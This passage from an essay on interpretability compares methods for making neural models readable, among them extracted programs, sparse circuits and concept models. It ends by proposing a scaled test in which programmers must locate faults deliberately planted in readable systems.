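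Another commenter objected by citing Shane Legg's theorem that more powerful predictors must be more complex. Ruthenis replied that a complex model can still consist of parts that people understand separately. Wikipedia, for example, is far too complex for anyone to hold in mind, but people can find and read the article they need. This is a good answer to the theorem, which concerns only total complexity. The analogy is weaker evidence about compressed models, because Wikipedia's editors wrote it for readers, with familiar titles and a lot of repetition that a compressor would remove.

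As more general evidence, Ruthenis notes that people can read their own models of the world. These models may not be fully readable, since nobody can define every concept they use, but Ruthenis answers that an external model as understandable as our own would be "symbolic enough". People's models show that some useful models are readable, but they are not the shortest possible ones.

### Fidelity, scale and checking

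Nobody has built Ruthenis's compressor, so only the other methods can be compared on results.

| Readable form | Largest case | Match with the system | What a person can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole programs | Small networks trained on one task | Same answers on all or at least 90% of inputs | Every line, and sometimes a proof for all inputs |
| Programs for attention heads | Llama-3B | Partial, and only for where heads attend | One head's rule at a time |
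| Sparse circuits | Tens of millions of non-zero weights | The circuit is part of the model but covers one task | Single connections and predicted failures |
| Concept models | Image classifiers | The model uses the concepts along with unnamed information | Predicted concepts and the effect of corrections |
| Programs by the learner | Small games | The planners run the code itself | Rules and plans, but not their origin |

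Extracted programs closely match the networks they came from only when those networks are small. TheoryCoder-2 doesn't need such a match because it plans with the code itself, but it can use only the abstractions that its language model writes down. The main obstacle for sparse transformers is the amount of computation they need. These limits call for different remedies, so we can't infer from success in small systems which method would work in a large one.

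### A test at useful scale

A fair test would require the readable system to perform a whole task without an opaque network behind it. Researchers could choose a practical task, such as completing Python code, and build readable systems at several sizes, each ten times larger than the last. The largest would be as capable as GPT-3, a level that Gao and colleagues name as a goal for sparse models. At each size, researchers would record how much computation the system needs to match an ordinary model.

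They would then secretly change one definition or connection in each system so that it fails on a certain kind of input. Programmers who had not built the system would have to find the fault and predict which other inputs it affects. One control group would get the same system with its definitions rewritten in an equivalent but obscure form, like the formula for the days of the month. Another would get the ordinary model and the usual tools for studying it.

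If the definitions are simple given earlier ones, the time to find a fault should grow much more slowly than the system, because a reader has to follow only the relevant chain of definitions. If the time grows in proportion to size, or the readers do no better than either control group, the form is legible only in small examples. The readable system would also fail the test if its extra computation kept growing with size, even if people could understand every part.
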